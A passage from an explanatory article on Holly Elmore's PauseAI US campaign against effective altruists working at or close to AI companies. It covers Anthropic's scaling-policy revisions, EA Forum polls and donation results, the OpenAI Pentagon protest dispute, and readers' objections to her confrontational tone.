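The tactic worked on at least one bystander, Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed Elmore for *Foom Magazine* in late 2025. He had at first felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding, but Elmore's verdict made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving.

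Shapira supports a pause and thinks Elmore often notices things that others miss, but wanted her to separate moral criticism from guesses about motives. Elmore can say that taking a job at an AI company is wrong without knowing the person's motives, but she also guesses at them. When Dean Ball, a policy writer, joined OpenAI, she said he would have preferred Anthropic. Shapira pointed out that she could not know this, and Elmore agreed that she was speculating. Shapira worried that people who reject the guesswork would miss the moral point.

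Elmore's account of the people she names has also changed. In April 2025 she called them "deluded" and compared them to frogs in slowly heating water. By 29 June 2026 she was writing in her newsletter that everyone she had called out had "already made a conscious deal with the devil". These accusations differ, because people whose opinions drift under the influence of money and friends have not made a conscious deal. People who have made one are also unlikely to be shamed out of it, yet in the Shapira interview, published at about the same time, Elmore still hoped that harsh words would shake people awake.

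Elmore has suggested that AI developers could one day stand trial, as Nazi leaders did at Nuremberg for crimes that no law had defined when they committed them. She opposes vigilante justice, and says she wrote this to make employees imagine how people might judge them after a pause. Shapira preferred passing a law and punishing only those who broke it afterwards.

### Anthropic and its friends

Elmore criticises Anthropic more than any other company because it has the most credibility with people who worry about AI. *Is Anthropic Misanthropic?* (Wright, 2026), a conversation recorded on 18 February, included discussion of her call-out campaign, whether Amodei's "false dichotomies" speed up the AI race, and whether winning is the only constant in Anthropic's behaviour. Elmore told Shapira that Anthropic always defends itself by describing what would happen if it stopped, for instance that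 China would build the technology instead. She said that because Anthropic gets to imagine the alternative, it can always justify carrying on.

Her best evidence is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, in which the company promised to have certain safeguards in place before its models reached certain levels of ability. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped write the first version, had argued in the 2023 forum debate that such conditional promises were better than a pause. By Elmore's account, the company dropped the first set of promises, then the second, and largely gave up on the approach in the third version. She asked what else it would take for Hubinger to leave. A company can have good reasons to revise a policy, but outsiders were supposed to trust Anthropic because it had committed to safeguards in advance.

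Elmore also criticises people who take no salary from Anthropic. One is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* and thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Elmore compared him to a bank regulator whose office and friends are all at the bank. She says she asked him when he would write about Anthropic dropping its second policy, and he replied, "When they have a minute to breathe." She thought he would never be so considerate towards the government.

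Shapira doubted that Mowshowitz was as soft on Anthropic as Elmore claimed. He asked why she had not also called him out, since he praises Anthropic's coding tool on air and owns shares in AI companies. Elmore said that investing in AI companies was morally corrupting, but that Shapira's programme did not hype new models. When Shapira asked whether their friendship was biasing her, she said it could be. Her answer is good evidence that friendship affects people's judgement, but it also means that her list of people captured by the AI companies depends partly on who she likes.

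Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants the same treaty as Elmore, also objected to the call-outs. By her account, he compared them to executing prisoners of war and said he feared what she would do with power in his movement.

### The case for working with the companies

Many safety researchers need to experiment on the most powerful models, which the AI companies own. In a comment on the April 2025 post, calebp listed other reasons to work at the companies, such as influencing colleagues, shaping how the company uses its systems, and being able to warn governments. Cotton-Barratt added that a former employee has real expertise and a bigger platform. He thought a safety paper that Google DeepMind had just published would have had much less effect if outsiders had written it.

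Elmore replied that the science would not be ready in time and that public opinion mattered more. She expected that if every effective altruist resigned, almost nothing would change at the companies, while the movement would become clearer and more effective. This position is difficult to hold in full, because if safety staff do not affect what a company does, their replacements will do no harm, but the safety staff's main value to the company must then be the reputation they lend it. Elmore believes this, though she has not shown how much that reputation is worth.

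Others argue that at least one careful company should be at the frontier, because the race will continue without it. Karnofsky gave a version of this view in an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether stopping might convince governments to regulate, or whether people might laugh at the company and carry on racing. He did not think he could name a test result in advance that would settle the question.

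This is a reasonable description of the problem, but it should worry anyone relying on the careful company to stop. Its leaders would have to make the most important decision in its history without a fixed rule, while they and their colleagues stood to lose a great deal of money.

### Whether employees keep quiet

Elmore's claim that working for an AI company corrupts everyone is too strong. If dependence on a company silenced people as thoroughly as she thinks, few employees would speak up in public. More than a thousand signed the July petition, but that probably took little courage, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The Statement on Superintelligence is a better example. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed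 it, as a reader noted under Carlsmith's post.

Carlsmith had not signed. When the reader asked why, he said he might still sign, but first wanted to work out how far safe technology should have to wait for public support. Elmore could call this the flexible reasoning she complains about. But fear of his new employer does not explain his hesitation very well, because he had already backed the right kind of global ban under his own name, in a post he showed to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

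Her claim that insiders have little power looks stronger. A reader in the same discussion observed that many Anthropic employees seem to agree with Carlsmith about the danger, but their views don't appear to guide the company's lobbying. Shapira suggested to Elmore that recruits could refuse to join unless the company let them say publicly that somebody should stop it. If enough did so together, they would have some of a union's bargaining power.

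Elmore partly agreed. She suspected that Anthropic already did some things to keep its employees happy, such as talking about the option of a pause. This is hard to reconcile with her view that the company influences its employees but they don't influence it. Even if one new recruit may have no effect on Anthropic's course, a few hundred employees who doubt the company's story might.

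## How effective altruists and AI safety researchers responded

Effective altruists can want a pause without thinking PauseAI US is the right group to campaign for it, and can donate to the group while resenting how Elmore talks about them. People have taken nearly every combination of these positions. Elmore thinks many EA Forum readers, especially younger and less involved ones, like the idea of a pause about as much as the general public does, unlike the funders and Bay Area professionals she mainly blames.

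### How many want a pause

One forum user ran a poll because people on both sides of the AI debate kept claiming that effective altruists were on the other side. Voters placed themselves on a 21-point scale from subsidising the fastest possible development to never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any job a person can. Of the 39 people who voted, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and 21% wanted one after a certain event or threshold, such as a major disaster. Another 31% preferred other regulation, 5% were neutral and 5% wanted to speed up AI at a safer American company.

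About three in five respondents supported a halt under some conditions, but only 15 wanted one immediately or permanently. The user who ran the poll warned that so few volunteers might not represent the movement. People who vote in a poll about pausing AI probably already care about the subject. The scale also put very different policies on a single line, so someone who liked two options far apart on it may have picked a point between them.

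The answers to a second question in the same poll were less favorable to Elmore's position. Of the 27 people who answered, roughly 70% thought it was acceptable to work for an AI company in some capacity, and about half of those accepted even work that makes the models more powerful. A fair number of effective altruists seem to want to halt AI but do not condemn the people building it.

A reader later challenged Elmore's farewell post by citing the poll's finding that only 5% wanted to accelerate AI. Another reader replied that this missed her point, which was mainly to accuse people who think the companies have a double-digit chance of killing everyone but still stay friendly with them or take a salary from them. The poll results don't refute that charge, and the answers about jobs tend to support it.

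The leaders of the field have moved some way towards campaigning. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, surveyed those who were coming. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future before 2100. They favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations when asked which areas most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

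Elmore would have found that result hard to imagine in 2023, when people mocked her for suggesting a campaign. But "advocacy" can mean lobbying for a modest transparency law, and the organisers did not ask about a pause. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause to have its own category with "much more" funding. They admitted this would be difficult but thought the alternatives looked fragile.

Some forum readers doubted that the summit represented the field. One complained that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared similar views and then reported that leaders agreed. Another suggested checking whether they had invited the sharpest critic from each camp, and named Elmore as the likely choice from PauseAI. If few pause campaigners attended, though, the support for advocacy came mostly from people outside their camp, which makes it more significant.

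### Rationalists and the public

Elmore has even less patience with the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that overlaps heavily with AI safety and debates on the website LessWrong. In June 2025 she called them cowards who would rather imagine colonising galaxies than protect people.

Some popular posts on LessWrong don't fit that description. *robo's Shortform* (2024) complained that people worried about AI had tried to stop others from building dangerous systems by researching how to build AI. According to robo, they had considered it gauche to ask governments for a ban and were unprepared when the public was receptive. robo thought the community was still making the same mistake, as almost nobody was writing about what governments could do if 40% of people became seriously afraid. The comment got 120 karma.

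In November 2026, Katja Grace argued in a LessWrong post that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She dismissed fears of a permanent halt and objected to people who treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that campaigners might awaken. The post got 398 karma, so LessWrong readers may like the argument for involving the public. But Grace was writing about disagreements with people around her, and a good number of them evidently still don't accept it.

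A forum reader who praised Elmore's courage told her that the public would probably come to agree with her, but would also repeat bad arguments about AI's water use and copyright. This bothered the reader but did not seem to bother Elmore. There is some reason for concern, since Elmore said in 2024 that PauseAI US welcomes anyone who wants a pause, for whatever reason, including artists worried about their jobs and climate activists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* supports that approach, arguing that the AI safety community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. On this view, hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can rally only so many people.

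Some LessWrong users also oppose a pause outright. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post that had only 10 karma, wolajacy (2026) argues that the recent speed of AI depends on a surge of investment. wolajacy expects a pause to break the momentum and scare off investors, so that progress would have to wait for computer chips to improve, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. The investment argument is a better version of the worry about a permanent halt than the one Grace answered, because investors could remember how valuable AI was and still keep their money elsewhere.

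Others are still deciding. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it started with different answers to the title question and convinced each other on many points.

### Donors, voters and funders

Individual effective altruists paid for much of Elmore's early work. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, she said that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 had let her leave her job, and that she had also won an individual grant. The supporter who gave $90,000 in late 2024 donated it as a single bitcoin. This donor was disappointed that the big funders still spent most of their money on technical safety, which the donor thought would not be ready in time. Another forum reader has given $30,000.

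The EA Forum's 2024 donation election measured support among a wider group. Readers ranked charities, and the top three shared a prize fund. The organisers repeatedly eliminated the charity with the fewest first-place votes and passed its votes to each voter's next choice. According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), 485 people voted and 166 of them ranked PauseAI US, 43 in first place. Two of the three winners, the Shrimp Welfare Project (36) and Rethink Priorities (32), had fewer first-place votes. But both appeared on many more ballots and overtook PauseAI US as other charities were eliminated. PauseAI US received none of the prize fund, while each winner received between about $7,800 and $9,500.

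Of the 44 people who ranked every charity, ten put PauseAI US last, twice as many as any other charity. One reader who noticed this thought it was mostly noise, since few people fill in a whole ballot, but took it as some evidence that the group was unusually polarising.

Elmore later said she had spent a lot of time answering demanding questions during the election. It brought in some separate donations and was worth her time financially, but she had also hoped it would help effective altruists understand PauseAI. By the end of 2025 she no longer thought trying to help them understand was worth the effort.

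The large funders' views are harder to determine. Elmore told voters that Open Philanthropy's refusal was "for political reasons". A more cautious reader pointed out that a funder who says no may strongly oppose an organisation or think it fell just short of the standard for funding. In the 2024 fundraising discussion, someone else asked whether other funders' refusals should count as evidence against PauseAI US. They saw risks either way, including that donors who copy a few grantmakers may miss good opportunities.

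Readers also argued about conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Elmore believed that he left grant decisions to others because of these investments, but suspected that those people were biased towards the industry anyway. Another commenter doubted that this was his reason. Nobody produced evidence that his investments had affected the fund's treatment of PauseAI US.

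The shortage of money affects more groups than Elmore's. In November 2026, Vael Gates, who founded the campaign group Humans in Control, reviewed the field in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Gates (2026) argued that grassroots campaigning may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how urgent it is, and that new money would help most within weeks. People at the February summit broadly agreed that AI safety lacked talented people more than money. Both could be true if the money goes mainly to research and policy institutes. Gates, a former campaigner, is not a neutral judge, but a group that relies on small donations and has three staff to run its lobbying could use more money.

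### The Pentagon protest

Mikhail Samin made the most detailed complaint about Elmore's conduct. He attended the February 2024 protest at OpenAI's offices and thought the announcement was misleading even after Elmore corrected her mistake about the charter.

The announcement said that OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy and that, a week later, *TIME* had reported that the company was taking the Pentagon as a client. It called on OpenAI to end the relationship. It did not mention that the work involved building open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussing ways to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people. Samin also argued that the policy covered only OpenAI's public services, so even the old version would not have stopped the company from signing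 a separate military contract.

He said that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought OpenAI's work might be helping Israel, and that one of his housemates no longer wanted to come after hearing the details. He thought people should become more willing to join a protest as they learn more about it. He asked the EA community to find a way to stop individuals from putting out misleading messages.

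Elmore published her account first. She wrote that she had planned a general protest and added the military demand when the news broke, but that a pause remained the main demand. She had spent hours tracking down the wrong word, and meant to have her first employee check future publicity. She considered the accusation of deception unfair. She also rejected Samin's remedy, because PauseAI US was not an EA organisation and would not submit to the community's oversight. This was a reasonable answer to the remedy, but most of her account dealt with the charter, which was not his main complaint.

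One commenter divided the dispute into twelve points and sided with Samin about the wording. They thought an ordinary reader would assume the work involved conventional military activity, feel misled on learning the truth, and stop listening to the organisation. In their view, the mix-up over the charter didn't change this. They added that people who think both sides are distorting the facts usually do nothing, which helps the more powerful side. But they declined to call the announcement deceptive, because that depends on what Elmore intended.

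Elmore accepted this more readily. She said she had not expected people to think of weapons, and that she and her proofreaders knew the subject too well to see how a newcomer would read the text. In other publicity, she had mentioned that the policy still banned weapons.

Her explanation is incomplete, because Samin had warned her. In messages he quoted from the end of January, he told her that people without the context might take one of her tweets to mean OpenAI was helping with military offensives. This does not prove that she meant to mislead anyone, and she may have taken the warning for another of his quibbles. Samin was not consistent about her motives. He first said he was not accusing her personally, then wrote that the organisers may have kept the wording because it suited them. Another reader said this was plainly an accusation of lying. Samin later became more confident that the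 organisers had known. The announcement was misleading, but the evidence about Elmore's intentions is weak.

### Objections to Elmore's manner

When Elmore accused the movement of lacking courage in June 2025, some people with inside experience agreed. A former OpenAI employee replied that they had struggled with this too, especially at the company. They said that AI companies had made it uncool to warn that racing ahead could kill everyone, and that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think they are immune. A technical researcher who works with AI companies when doing so improves safety said that the policy professionals they met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. The researcher warned that nobody will listen to people who gain power without ever having voiced an opinion.

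Others thought she had found a real problem but chosen a poor way to deal with it. One reader agreed that many people in AI governance lacked courage, but said that shouting at them mostly creates strife unless they have a clear path to follow.

The forum's votes suggest that readers minded the tone more than the accusation. Her April 2025 post about selling out scored 3 karma from 60 votes, with approval and disapproval nearly cancelling out. But two of her comments expressing frustration at how close effective altruism was to the AI companies scored 51 and 39. A reader who collected these scores pointed out that her posts about AI had generally done well over the previous two years, and that sharply worded posts tend to lose karma whatever their merits.

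The later posts caused more trouble because she addressed them to "you". One reader who was undecided about a pause said this irritated them when they might have been considering her case. Elmore answered that they felt lumped in because they identified as an effective altruist, but the reader replied that they did not identify as one.

Elmore had a worse exchange with a reader called Tristan, who said she was driving away potential supporters. He asked whether her donors had come from her angry posts or from her earlier ones arguing for a pause. Elmore accused him of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable, and told him that PauseAI didn't need him. Another reader pointed out that Tristan had worked with her organising director, Felix De Simone, on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress, and said they would have recommended Tristan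 to her for a job in Washington.

The donor who had given $30,000 partly answered Tristan's question. They named two of her earlier posts as reasons for giving, one on AI safety advocacy and one on the possible sentience of AI systems, and said it was a bad idea to write off people like them. A reader defended the antagonistic tone, arguing that it works well on people who still care about the movement's causes but are tired of its manners and its deference to certain organisations. Such people, the reader said, learn that they can organise outside the movement. This is plausible and would explain some of the praise she received, but the reader gave no examples. The donor's account is also limited, since it is only one case, though the donation was large.

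Some responses were about substance more than politeness. One reader thought the disagreement depended on a few uncertain questions: how well a pause movement would work, how much safety research people can do inside the companies, and how likely catastrophe is. Elmore replied that effective altruists assume they must stay on good terms with the industry, and so hardly consider alternatives. The reader asked for figures on what PauseAI's campaigning had achieved and cost, and wondered why she was so confident if she had none. She needs a good answer, because effective altruists ask the same of charities that offend nobody.

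Another reader disagreed with her farewell post, though not very confidently. They thought fear of social consequences was the main reason more people didn't openly oppose working for the companies. They also suggested that most effective altruists cannot easily judge whether changing a company from within makes sense, so they defer to people who favour it.

Elmore is no longer alone in condemning the movement as a whole. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead.

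By Elmore's account, the forum's moderators also reprimanded her for being upset that many forum users were part of the problem, in the same week that the forum highlighted one of her posts. She took the reprimand to mean that she could not make her case if it made people feel bad. She mostly stopped commenting, partly because she did not want to lose an account with so much karma. She does not quote her comment or the moderators' message, so it is unclear whether they objected to her argument or to how she treated other users. One of her critics in the discussion sympathised, saying that the forum should not ban people for being impolite while making useful points.

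### In person

PauseCon 2026 won over a participant who later wrote about it to PauseAI US. The participant works for an organisation that already wants an international treaty, so the conference did not change their mind about a pause. They had seen the group's arguments online and expected to disagree with it more, even after allowing for people being meaner online.

PauseAI US had told volunteers that it "cautiously" supports some technical safety work, a position that one reader of the participant's account thought was insane. The reader argued that many developers see no danger and will carry on, so worried researchers who leave the field can only slow things down a little. Without an international agreement, the reader thought, those researchers should put everything into alignment. The participant replied that they supported many kinds of alignment research, but that some work presented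 as safety work, such as automating AI research, mostly makes AI more powerful.

They were less sure about Elmore's manner. In her talk she recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", which seemed inconsistent with a workshop on holding polite, professional conversations with congressional staff, where nobody encouraged the volunteers to yell at people on social media.
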